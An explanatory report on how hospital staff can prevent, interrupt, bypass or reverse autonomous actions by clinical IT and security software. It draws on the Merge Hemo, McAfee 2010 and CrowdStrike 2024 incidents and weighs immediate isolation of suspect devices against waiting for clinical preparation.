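# Human Override of Clinical IT Systems That Act on Their Own

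## What do clinical IT systems do on their own, and what is an override?

Clinical IT systems are the software, computers and networked devices that hospital staff use to order treatment, read results, give drugs and monitor patients. Many of them take autonomous actions, meaning that they change other systems, or what staff can do, without a person approving each change. For example, security software cuts a computer off the network, a standby server takes over from a failed one, and a drug cabinet stays locked until a pharmacist has approved the order. An override is a human act that prevents, interrupts, bypasses or reverses an autonomous action.

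Staff may need to override a system even when it works as designed. For example, disconnecting a malware-infected machine from the network can protect the hospital but endanger the patient connected to that machine.

### The main systems

Most clinical work passes through the electronic health record, where clinicians write orders, read results and document care. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the US government's health-IT office, lists medication errors, missing images, late follow-up of tests and cancelled procedures as possible consequences of an outage.

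More specialised systems feed the record. A laboratory system follows each specimen from collection to result, and an imaging system stores and displays scans. Interfaces are the software links that carry orders from the record to these systems and results back. ONC warns that if someone stops and restarts an interface badly, data in transit can disappear or become corrupted without any alert to users.

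An automated dispensing cabinet is a computerised medicine cupboard on the ward that releases drugs and records what is removed. Infusion pumps deliver fluids and drugs at a set rate. Patient monitors continuously measure vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Networked monitors also send their readings elsewhere, typically to a central station where one nurse can watch several patients.

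The hospital network connects all of these systems, and it also gives attackers a way in. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported a hidden entry point in one model of patient monitor that could let an outsider change the device's configuration. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed*, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, told staff to stop using any monitor that relied on remote monitoring features, and to take the others off the network and use them locally. The FDA later described a software patch that removed networking altogether, after which staff could see the vital signs only when they were physically with the patient.

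### Three families of autonomous action

Security actions aim to stop an attack from spreading. Endpoint security software runs on each computer, detects suspected attacks, and can block files or isolate the machine. Isolation means cutting a device or network segment off from the rest of the network. Usually a team called a security operations centre, often off site, also watches for attacks and can impose or lift isolation.

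Microsoft says its Defender product contains attacks without a human step. The software combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains or disables them. In a case study from QNET, a direct-selling company, Microsoft reported that isolating one workstation took 128 seconds from the first alert, including 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response. This is a single incident reported by the vendor, at a company that is not a hospital, so it shows little beyond what speed is possible. Microsoft also claims at least 99% precision for such containment, but up to one action in a hundred could still affect a machine that nobody had compromised. None of the signals Microsoft lists concerns what a machine is doing for a patient.

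Recovery actions respond to breakdowns. In a failover, a standby takes over from a failed system; failback is the later return to the original. For example, ONC recommends an uninterruptible power supply, either batteries or a flywheel, that takes over instantly when the power fails, before anyone could approve the switch, and keeps the health record running for at least ten minutes. For large hospitals, ONC also recommends a "warm site", a backup data centre more than 50 miles away that holds current patient data and can run the entire record less than eight hours after activation, with a written policy on when to activate it. If a person applies that policy, starting the warm site is not an autonomous action, no matter how much of the later work is done by software.

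Clinical interlocks and routing act on care directly. An interlock is a rule built into a system that blocks an action until a condition is met, such as a pharmacist's approval. A hard stop is an interlock in ordering software that the prescriber cannot dismiss alone. A pop-up warning that the prescriber can click away is not an interlock, because it changes nothing by itself. Routing sends an order, result or message to a destination that nobody chose at the time. For example, a test result goes to the doctor who ordered the test, even if that doctor is off duty.

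The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes an interlock on a hypothetical insulin pump for intensive care. The pump requires an electronic medication order, but a nurse who has only a doctor's spoken order can override the requirement. The pump then sends the doctor reminders to complete the electronic order. AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions through other systems, could in principle take any of these kinds of action.

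### Automated, autonomic, autonomous

Vendors and researchers use the words "automated", "autonomic" and "autonomous" differently. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three. Automated systems need a person to start them and follow fixed rules. Autonomic systems adapt and manage themselves under limited human oversight. Autonomous systems operate without human intervention.

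On that scale, Microsoft's isolation feature, which the company calls autonomous, is autonomic because security staff can exempt machines beforehand and release them afterwards. The backup battery does not fit anywhere on the scale, because it follows a fixed rule but nobody starts it. The labels describe whole systems, but a nurse facing a blank screen has to deal with a single action, which either a fixed rule or a machine-learning model can produce.

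Sheridan and Verplank earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also distinguished types of automation by whether a machine gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action or carries one out. One product can rank high on some of these and low on others. Security software might do all of the detection and analysis, then wait for an analyst to choose the response. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. An analyst who once isolated computers by hand now has to notice that software has done it, work out why, and judge whether to undo it.

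Systems also differ in when a person can intervene. Some wait for approval before acting, while others act under the supervision of someone who can step in. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a documentation page from about 2024, describes a product that offers both as settings. One setting requires approval for every removal of a suspect file. Another requires it only for files in core operating-system folders, and the software handles some or all of the rest by itself. Under full automation, which Microsoft recommends and has made the default for new customers since August 2020, the software acts first and staff can undo the result.

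Requiring approval and full automation differ most when nobody reviews the action. In Microsoft's product, an action awaiting approval expires after seven days and counts as rejected, so the suspect file stays where it was. Under full automation, the action stands unless someone reverses it. Neither default is obviously safer in a hospital, where the suspect file may be ransomware or part of the software that runs a scanner.

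York's insulin pump illustrates supervision at the bedside. Its software estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different dosing scale and a 30% chance that the patient should stay on the current one. It starts the change and displays a marker showing how uncertain the choice was. The clinician can then look more closely, with the new dosing already under way.

### Four kinds of override

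In an invented case, a patient recovering from heart surgery in a side room is attached to a networked monitor. The monitor shows the heart rhythm and sounds alarms in the room. It also sends the readings to a central station, where one nurse watches twelve patients. One night the hospital's security software flags the monitor as compromised and disconnects it from the network.

The monitor can be isolated even though it runs no security software. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365* reported a technique called reverse isolation, in which Defender makes all the devices it controls block communication with the suspect device. The bedside screen keeps working, but the central station stops receiving data from that bed.

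| Override | What the person does | In the monitor example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stops the action from happening at all | Before any alert, the security team exempts the monitor from automatic containment |
| Interrupt | Halts the action partway | An analyst cancels the isolation before it has taken full effect |
| Bypass | Leaves the system as it is and gets the clinical task done by another route | A nurse sits in the side room and watches the bedside screen |
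| Reverse | Undoes the completed action | The security team releases the monitor and the readings return to the central station |

A hospital can have any one of these without the others. Prevention works only if someone thought to exempt this monitor in advance. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular devices, accounts and network addresses, but advises against it because an exempt device is easier to attack.

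An analyst would rarely have time to interrupt an action at the speeds Microsoft reports. At QNET, the isolation was complete 26 seconds after the software selected its response. An interruption is more likely to help when the software acts in stages. If the software is about to cut off all twelve monitors and an analyst stops it after the first, eleven patients keep their remote monitoring, but the patient in the side room has already lost it.

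The people who can reverse the action are probably nowhere near the ward. In the version of Defender that Microsoft documents for smaller businesses, someone opens the security portal, finds the action in the history and selects "Undo". A ward nurse would not normally have a login. An analyst with a login can restore the connection but cannot watch the patient in the meantime. Restoring the connection also does not help with an alarm that went unheard ten minutes earlier because no staff were in the room.

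The nurse can bypass the problem without anyone's permission if a colleague can cover the other eleven patients. The monitor stays isolated, so if the security software was right, this is the only override that also keeps the attacker contained. Hospitals prepare some bypasses in advance. Downtime procedures are the paper and manual methods staff use when clinical systems are unavailable. ONC recommends supplementing the paper with a read-only copy of the health record, refreshed at least hourly. Emergency access, or "break-glass", lets anyone authorised use blocked records or functions in an emergency, with later review.

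Microsoft also limits how long its automatic device isolation lasts. This safeguard is useful, but it is not an override, because no person ends the isolation and the timer runs regardless of the patient's condition.

### The time budget

Whether an override is any use depends on how long it takes. The time budget compares the time a patient can safely go without a function with the time people need to restore or replace it:

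*time to notice + time to understand + time to reach someone with authority + time to decide + time to carry out < time the patient can do without the function*

The time available for an override starts running when the function stops, even if nobody has noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heart patient can safely go ten minutes without anyone watching the rhythm. The nurse takes four minutes to notice the gap on the central screen and five to establish that the fault is in the network and not the monitor. Reaching the on-call security analyst takes fifteen minutes, the analyst's decision takes five, and the release takes one. Reversal therefore takes thirty minutes, which is too long. For the bypass, the nurse still needs four minutes to notice the gap, but only one to see that the patient is unwatched (she need not know why) and one to walk to the room. She doesn't have to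 call anyone, so the bypass takes six minutes, which is within the limit.

The bypass also makes the reversal less urgent. A nurse watching at the bedside replaces the function the patient lost, so the analyst can work on the reversal for as long as the ward can spare the nurse.

Nuclear engineers have made the same comparison in much more detail. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) describes a method that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to estimate how likely people are to fail at a necessary task. The method breaks a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. These match the steps above fairly closely, if reaching someone in authority is counted as interteam coordination.

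Xing and colleagues treat the time required and the time available as probability distributions, because neither is a fixed number. Write *P*<sub>t</sub> for the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, and *P*<sub>c</sub> for the probability that people get the task wrong for other reasons, such as misreading the situation. The overall probability of failure is then

1 − (1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>t</sub>)

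If *P*<sub>c</sub> is 10% and *P*<sub>t</sub> is 20% (again invented figures), the override fails 28% of the time. It matters to use distributions because averages hide long delays. An analyst who usually answers in five minutes but takes an hour one night in ten has an average of about ten and a half minutes, yet on those slow nights the answer comes too late for a patient who can wait only twenty.

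The two times are difficult to estimate even in a nuclear plant. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop that gathered specialists' advice on how to estimate them. The paper treats the time available as ending when "undesired consequences occur". On a ward, that point varies from patient to patient and from hour to hour. Hospitals can compare the two times in the same way, but they should not use the nuclear method's error rates.

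It applies to a whole hospital as well as to one bed. ONC asks each patient care area to keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. It says the policy should ideally trigger the warm site before an unplanned outage has lasted two hours, and allows just under eight more hours for the site to come up. A hospital that barely met each figure could spend almost ten hours without its health record but have enough paper forms for only eight. ONC gives these figures on separate worksheets and does not add them up.

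## What goes wrong when security software acts on a clinical machine?

Security software can disable a clinical machine even when there is no attack. In 2016 a routine malware scan blacked out a monitor during a heart procedure. In 2010 an antivirus update mistook part of Windows for a virus, and in 2024 another company's update crashed the computers that received it. Both updates disrupted hospitals in several US states. How fast the hospitals recovered depended largely on what the update had done to each machine and where someone had to be to undo it.

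### Scanning and quarantine

Antivirus software checks files against a list of known malware patterns that the vendor updates at least daily. When a program asks Windows to open a file, an on-access scan holds up the request until it has checked the file. A scheduled scan works through the disk at set times, whether or not anyone is using the machine. Either kind can briefly lock a program out of its own data. Most office software tolerates this, but a program that displays live readings from a patient's heart may not.

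Newer products also look for suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the US security company installs a program called a "sensor" on each computer, which compares what other programs are doing with rules sent over the internet. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and starts early in the boot process so that it can stop malware before it runs. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

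When a file matches a pattern, the software denies access to it and then cleans, deletes or quarantines it, depending on the settings. Quarantine moves the file to a locked store where no program can run it. The person at the machine may see a message naming the file and the supposed virus, or notice only that something has stopped working. An administrator can restore a quarantined file at the machine or from a central console if the machine still runs.

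The harm is worse when security software deletes patient data. Merge Healthcare's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2016) warned eye clinics that antivirus software might mistake a new patient image for an unwanted file and permanently delete it, which could lead to misdiagnosis. The company told clinics to exclude their image folders from scanning and said it would take no further action. Clinics could therefore override the software only by excluding the folders in advance, which depended on their reading the notice before they lost an image.

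### Isolation

Isolation affects the whole computer, not just one file. Microsoft says its software isolates a computer automatically when it determines "with high confidence" that the computer is compromised. The software then blocks all outside connections except those to required security services and any the customer has exempted. The computer stays on and can still open files on its own disk, but the health record and laboratory results stop loading. A nurse could easily mistake this for an ordinary network fault.

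Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests Automatic Device Isolation in Defender for Endpoint* says the preview covers only end-user workstations that Defender manages. These could include the computer at a nurses' station but not an infusion pump.

The security team lifts the isolation from a web console, but the command has to reach the isolated computer. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from a security-monitoring company, describes machines that lose contact with the console and stay cut off. One cause is a VPN that carries all of a computer's traffic and leaves it unable to reach Microsoft's service. Someone then has to take a script to the computer and run it as an administrator. In a hospital at night, this requires a technician on site with the right password, because an analyst elsewhere can agree to the release but can't carry it out alone.

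Customers can reduce this risk in advance. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* explains how to specify programs or network addresses that stay connected during isolation. On the company's product blog, amibarayev (2025) acknowledges in *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* that certain critical services often need to keep running, and gives management tools and security products as examples. A hospital that wanted its health record to stay reachable would have to add it to the exclusions, but an attacker who controlled the computer could then try to use the same connection.

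Network equipment can also quarantine a device that has no security software on it. Many hospitals use network access control, which limits the parts of the network each device can reach. A failed check (for example, missing security updates), unusual traffic, or an alert from another product may trigger a quarantine. The control system then has the network switch or wireless access point move the device to a restricted segment, where it can reach at most a few repair servers. A patient monitor moved there loses its link to the central station, as the monitor did in the invented side-room case.

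The person at the bedside may see a lost-connection symbol, or nothing. Plugging the monitor into another socket often won't help, because the control system recognises the device wherever it connects. Network staff lift the quarantine through the control system or the switch. The block is in the network, so they can remove it without reaching the device, which avoids the problem Red Canary describes.

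### Merge Hemo, 2016

In a heart catheterisation, a doctor threads a thin tube, called a catheter, through a blood vessel to the heart. Merge Hemo, from the same company as the eye-care systems, measures and records the patient's vital data during the procedure. According to Softpedia's *Medical equipment crashes during heart procedure because of antivirus scan*, one unit collects data from the catheters and sends it through a cable to a computer, where a second program displays it.

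On 8 February 2016, in an unnamed US hospital, a computer screen went black during a cardiac catheterization. The patient was sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the application, and the team then completed the procedure successfully. The computer's antivirus software had been scanning it every hour. Alder (2016), in *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure*, adds that the scan covered every file, including patient data and images. According to Softpedia, Merge explained that the scan froze access to the live data and the application crashed.

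The event is in the FDA's database of adverse event reports. IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* quotes the report at length, including its conclusion that the cause was "the customer not following instructions concerning the installation of anti-virus software". This finding against the hospital seems to be Merge's own, because Softpedia explains that the manufacturer investigates such events and files the report, and the quoted text refers to "our experience" with badly configured antivirus software. IBTimes UK and Alder both present the finding as the result of an FDA investigation. None of these articles gives the hospital's side.

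Another FDA record, *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo software* (2017), gives some reason for caution. Merge began a recall on 28 March 2016, seven weeks after the incident, covering 18 versions of the software, including 9.40.1, the version involved. The monitor could fail to communicate with the computer when staff switched the system on, and the FDA attributed this to software design. The incident happened mid-procedure, so this may be a different fault, and no source connects the two. But the software did have a communication fault of its own, and Merge had an interest in blaming the hospital.

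Staff in the room could restart the application but probably could not change the scan schedule. Unless someone changed it, a long enough procedure could have run into the next hourly scan. The useful override was to prevent the problem when setting up the antivirus software. The trade news site Healthcare Dive quotes Merge's guidelines, under which customers should scan only potentially vulnerable files and skip patient data and images.

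Hospitals have to keep up with changes to such instructions. GE Healthcare's *Mac-Lab/CardioLab Anti-Virus Installation Instructions* (2016), for a comparable system, went through four revisions in eighteen months. A July 2017 revision covered new versions of two McAfee products, and the next removed them five weeks later. A hospital that followed the July instructions promptly would have had to check its work again in August.

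### McAfee, 2010

At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee posted a faulty update for its corporate customers, according to a news agency report on Fox News's website (2015). The update misidentified svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many background services, as the virus W32/Wecorl.a. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, said the error affected computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that McAfee's software blocked and quarantined the file, which made the computer shut down.

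Many computers then restarted repeatedly and lost their network connection. Users saw a message that svchost.exe contained a virus, so some looked for the wrong problem, a case of automation surprise. A systems administrator at Illinois State University told reporters he had first thought a virus was the cause. The next day, a student newspaper still reported that a virus had infected McAfee's program.

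*McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reported that McAfee's central management tool had helped distribute the faulty file but could not repair the affected machines because they were offline. Technicians had to start each computer in a reduced mode, copy over a correction file, replace svchost.exe if it was missing, and restart. One reader of Bruneau's post repaired some machines remotely with a start-up script, but this worked only where svchost.exe was still in place.

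IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported a security executive's estimate that each computer would take 30 minutes to repair by hand. It also listed the loss of USB among the symptoms, which would have made it harder to copy repair files from a memory stick. Fu, in *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, says the faulty McAfee update affected 2,500 of the 6,000 computers at Upstate University Hospital in New York. At half an hour each, the repairs would take 1,250 hours of work, so 25 technicians (an invented number) would need 50 hours to finish. How long a computer stays out of use therefore depends on its place in the queue, and a hospital that hasn't ranked its computers by clinical need may repair those in an office before those on a ward.

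When the University of Kentucky's hospital discovered the problem at about 10:30 a.m., about 40% of its computers were already affected. In the Kentucky Kernel's *McAfee update infects hospital computers* (2010), a hospital official said that staff switched to paper and that the downtime procedures worked "without a hitch". By 4:30 p.m. the hospital was well on the way to a full repair, which it expected to finish the next day.

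A spokeswoman for Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, said that about a third of the state's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating patients without traumas in their emergency rooms. The hospitals still admitted people with gunshot wounds and other potentially fatal injuries. None of these reports mentions harm to a patient, but they date from the day or soon after, come mostly from officials, and include nobody who had checked outcomes.

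McAfee blamed its own testing. AFP, in *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010), quoted an executive who said that a recent change to the test environment had let the faulty file through. Jason, an IT worker who attended a briefing by a McAfee engineer, wrote in the blog post *Follow-up* (2010) that an employee had altered the test environment to match one government customer's systems, and nobody changed it back. Jason also wrote that McAfee could not quickly withdraw the file because the company had copied it to many servers. This is one listener's account, but it fits what McAfee said in public.

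Customers had some control. According to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010), McAfee said that companies were unaffected if they had left an optional scanning feature off, which was the default. American organisations that installed updates automatically were among the worst hit. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of network problems, described giving each update to a small pilot group first.

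Responding quickly also helped, but only partly. According to Georgia Tech's *OIT Briefs Campus on Antivirus Update Mishap*, the university's IT office learned of the problem at 9:15 a.m. and went back to the previous update at 10:00. The problem still affected more than 500 machines, and the office published repair instructions at noon.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, just after midnight on the US east coast, and withdrew them 78 minutes later. In that time, online Windows computers with a recent version of the sensor received the rules and crashed.

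The fault went back to February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks through channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for months because every earlier rule of this type, and all twelve automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

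One of the July rules required a specific value for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the rule because the program also assumed there would be 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. A simple check of the list's length would have prevented the crash, and a staged release would have limited it to the first group of computers.

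The sensor acted on its own when it installed new rules that nobody at the hospital had approved, and the crash was an accidental result. The sensor had not misidentified a harmless file as malware, as McAfee's software had.

Customers' update settings could not have held the file back, because they applied to the sensor program and not to its rules, which came through a separate channel. Customers could stay one or two versions behind the newest sensor, but this probably gave no protection, because the fault affected version 7.11 and later, and 7.11 had been available for almost five months. Setting the sensor to report suspicious activity instead of blocking it presumably made no difference either, because the crash happened while the sensor was still evaluating the rule. By 6 August, CrowdStrike had given customers a choice of where and when to install new rules, and listed this among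 its remedies.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effect on US hospitals from outside their networks. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses to detect ransomware attacks. The study covered organisations that use Epic, a widely used health record system. Every three hours, the researchers counted how many of a hospital's addresses responded, and they recorded a disruption when the count differed from the previous two weeks' pattern by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also tested the web addresses through which other software requests data from the health record.

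Researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Address scans detected 553, and tests of health record connections detected the other 206. Failures of those connections rose from an average of 6 a day beforehand to 128 on the day of the disruptions.

The researchers then examined 1,098 services that had gone down. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, imaging systems and staff portals for reading patient records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff schedules and printers, and 58 supported research. The remaining 631 had no clinical relevance or could not be identified. (These figures add up to one fewer than the total.)

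Half of the affected health record connections recovered within about five hours. In the address scans, the paper reports that 321 "services" (58.1%) recovered within six hours and 43 (7.8%) took more than 48. Those percentages fit a total of 553, so the figures probably refer to hospitals.

The researchers inferred outages from internet addresses that stopped responding, and no clinician confirmed what staff on the wards had lost. The researchers also inferred the cause from the timing and did not establish which hospitals ran CrowdStrike's software, so some of the 759 may have had unrelated faults. The scans could not detect most computers behind a hospital's firewall, so a ward full of crashed workstations might have been missed. The study gives no data on harm to patients.

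Repair again took hands-on work at each computer. CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as in the week before it. This figure covers all its customers, not just hospitals.

### Why staff on the ward could do so little

In all three cases, the software acted without any information about patients, so it handled a computer in use during a heart procedure the same way as one in the payroll office. The Merge Hemo scan ran on a schedule, McAfee's program matched a file to a pattern, and CrowdStrike's sensor installed the new rules because the computer was online.

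The vendors stopped the two updates from spreading, but that did not fix computers that already had them. Both updates also disabled the remote connection that technicians would normally have used for repairs. A doctor or nurse could only restart the machine, find one that still worked or turn to paper. At Kentucky about 60% of computers were unaffected, so a working one was probably nearby. Finding one would have been harder in a hospital where every computer had received CrowdStrike's update, because the spare machines would have failed too.

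The three cases show that security software can disable a clinical function by mistake, and that people may have to restore it by hand. None of them involved isolation, so they provide no evidence on how often automatic isolation cuts off a healthy machine in a hospital, or what happens to the patient when it does.

### Are such errors rare, and cheaper than going unprotected?

Even if errors like these are rare overall, one can disable much of a hospital at once. About 42% of the computers at Upstate failed on the same day after McAfee's 2010 update, and a hospital can't plan for that with an average across all of McAfee's customers. Security software is commonly defended on the grounds that such errors are rare and that unprotected computers would do hospitals far more harm. McAfee made the first argument when it said the update had affected less than half of one per cent of its business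 customers. IEEE Spectrum notes that the company claimed 60 million business users, and half of one per cent of those would be 300,000.

Small errors are not rare. According to the report on Fox News's website, antivirus programs commonly misidentify legitimate files, and another vendor's product had locked up computers only a month earlier. An earlier McAfee update had quarantined ordinary programs, including Excel. A reader quoted in the SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* counted 3,700 quarantined files on just over 100 computers. After a later McAfee error, a customer told the SANS Internet Storm Center that the company's repair tool could not recover files on machines that had already shut down. Outages on the scale of 2010 and 2024 seem unusual. Mistakes that affect one clinic or one procedure may go unrecorded unless somebody reports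 them, so their number is unknown.

A stronger argument for security software is that the attacks it prevents can disrupt hospitals for much longer than its own failures do. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage, says that attacks that force hospitals into downtime procedures last more than 24 days on average and cost about $10 million. According to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, the 2017 WannaCry attack led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments in Britain's National Health Service and cost it £92 million. Twenty-four days is more than a hundred times the five-hour median outage that Tully and colleagues found for health record connections. Judged only by hours of disruption, security software would be worth having even if it caused a hundred such outages for every attack of that length it prevented. The comparison is rough, because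 restoring one connection does not mean that every ward computer works again, and neither figure measures harm to patients.

Leaving clinical machines unprotected has also caused problems. MIT Technology Review's *Computer Viruses Are Rampant on Medical Devices in Hospitals* (2012) reported that 664 devices at one Boston hospital ran old versions of Windows that the manufacturers would not change or let the hospital change, even to add antivirus software. Excluding folders from scanning, as Merge advised, also reduces protection, though by less.

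But hospitals can usually keep the software and reduce the risk by testing each update on a few machines first, or by scheduling scans for when no patient is on the table. These measures would have prevented or limited all three incidents, although in CrowdStrike's case only the vendor could have taken them.

Testing updates on some computers first leaves the others without the newest protection until the test ends. Jason's blog post describes a proposal to hold each McAfee update in a test group for perhaps four hours and then release it automatically. He also wanted to know how many of an organisation's detections came from the latest update, since that would show how much protection the delay would lose.

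## Should a hospital isolate suspect systems at once or wait for clinical approval?

A hospital should usually isolate an office computer as soon as its security software raises a credible alert. Somebody loses an hour or two of work if the alert is false, but ransomware, which locks an organisation's data so that attackers can demand payment to restore it, can spread through a network in minutes. The decision is harder for a monitor or pump in use on a patient. A short wait is often worth the risk there, but mainly if somebody uses the time to get a nurse to the bedside.

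### The case for each

Isolating a machine is much faster than investigating it. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), which describes an AI agent that plans responses to attacks, gives a few seconds for isolating a machine and around half an hour for scanning and reconfiguring the affected systems. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the gap is plausible, and a hospital that investigates first leaves the attacker connected while it does so. At night, getting a clinician's approval could take as long as the investigation. The clinician also knows what the patient needs but usually can't tell whether the alert is true.

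The case for waiting is that isolation can interrupt care, as it did for the heart patient in the side room, even when there is no attack. Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues (2026), in *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis*, built a simulated hospital network for testing defences. They argue that software should recommend high-impact steps and human operators should keep the power to approve, change or override them. Their software learned to tighten firewall rules against password-guessing attacks, but they did not test the approval step, which they left to future work.

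The agent that Gao and colleagues built shows why a check might be needed. It searches for the plan with the shortest total recovery time. That total doesn't include effects on patients, so disconnecting a monitor during an operation would add only a few seconds to it.

"Waiting for clinical approval" may mean waiting for a clinician's permission or for staff to prepare for the disconnection. Only preparation protects the patient, so a doctor's agreement over the phone does not make isolation safer. It is safer when a nurse is at the bedside, the medication list has been printed, or staff have set the pump to run on its own.

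### A rule for deciding

The choice comes down to comparing two expected harms. Isolate now if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the alert is true, *L* is the extra harm from the attack spreading during the wait, and *C* is the harm that the wait would let staff avoid. *L* counts only if there is an attack, so the rule multiplies it by *p*. An unprepared disconnection can hurt the patient whether or not the alert is true, so *C* stands alone.

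This example uses invented numbers to compare a billing computer with a heart monitor in use. During a real attack, waiting half an hour for clinical approval would do 20 units of harm across the hospital, whichever machine the attacker started from. Disconnecting the billing computer without warning would do 0.1 units of harm that waiting would avoid. Disconnecting the monitor would do 10, because nobody would be watching the patient's heart rhythm. The hospital should therefore isolate the billing computer at once if the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of being true (0.1 ÷ 20), but the monitor only if the chance is above 50% (10 ÷ 20).

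Whether *p*, the probability that an alert is correct, exceeds 50% depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers have compromised 10 of the 10,000 machines that the security software checks. The software flags 90% of the compromised machines and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. That gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so *p* is only about 8%. If an outbreak has already compromised 1,000 of the machines, the same software produces 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, and *p* rises to 91%.

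| Machine | *C* | Quiet day: *p* × *L* = 1.6 | Outbreak: *p* × *L* = 18.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing computer | 0.1 | Isolate | Isolate |
| Monitor in use | 10 | Wait | Isolate |

The same alert on the same monitor can justify waiting for clinical approval on Monday and isolating the monitor immediately on Tuesday, if the hospital learns overnight that an attack is under way. A hospital that always isolates or always asks first would make the wrong choice on one of those days.

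Microsoft claims at least 99% precision for its automatic containment. If that held in a hospital, *p* would be at least 99%, which would justify isolating even the monitor. But precision also depends on the base rate of attacks. A figure that holds across all of Microsoft's customers could be too high for a hospital with few attacks and many unusual devices.

"Wait" in the table can mean less than half an hour. In the side-room case, the nurse took six minutes to notice the gap and reach the patient. Someone who phones the ward before isolating the monitor could probably get her there sooner. Once she is watching the bedside screen, *C* might fall from 10 to 0.5, which is less than 1.6, so the security team should then isolate the monitor even on a quiet day. The team would have waited a few minutes for the nurse to arrive, and nobody would have had to settle whether the alert was true.

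The arithmetic also simplifies *C*. One benefit of waiting is that the hospital may discover the alert is false and leave the machine connected. This is more likely when *p* is low, so a low base rate favours waiting slightly more than the table suggests.

A more basic objection is that the rule adds up harm across different people. Isolating the monitor puts one identifiable patient at risk to protect others whom nobody can name yet. A nurse responsible for that patient may reasonably refuse this trade-off, whatever the value of *p*. The disagreement matters less when someone prepares the bedside first, which is another reason to prefer a short wait to immediate isolation.

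### How much harm ransomware does

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The researchers linked a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, affecting 163 hospitals.

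The researchers compared patients who were in a hospital on the day it discovered an attack with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so this comparison alone would exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals. They used two control groups. The first was hospitals in the same state, excluding those in the local referral area because they might have been receiving diverted patients. The second was hospitals that attackers would hit at least five weeks later.

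In the published version's appendix, Neprash and colleagues report that the in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points with the first control group, where the average rate was 3.74%, and by 1.40 points with the second, where it was 3.64%. Those are relative increases of 34% and 38%, or one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began.

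The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper's estimates were 0.77 points (21%, not quite statistically significant) and 1.2 points (36%). When the researchers excluded the two largest attacks from the published analysis, the increases were 1.15 points, significant only at the 10% level, and 1.26 points.

McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Perhaps some of the patients would have died soon anyway, or perhaps the attacks delayed discharges, so that people died in hospital instead of at home or in a hospice. Either would make the true loss smaller than the headline figure. On the other hand, the increase in hospital deaths was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption was causing the deaths.

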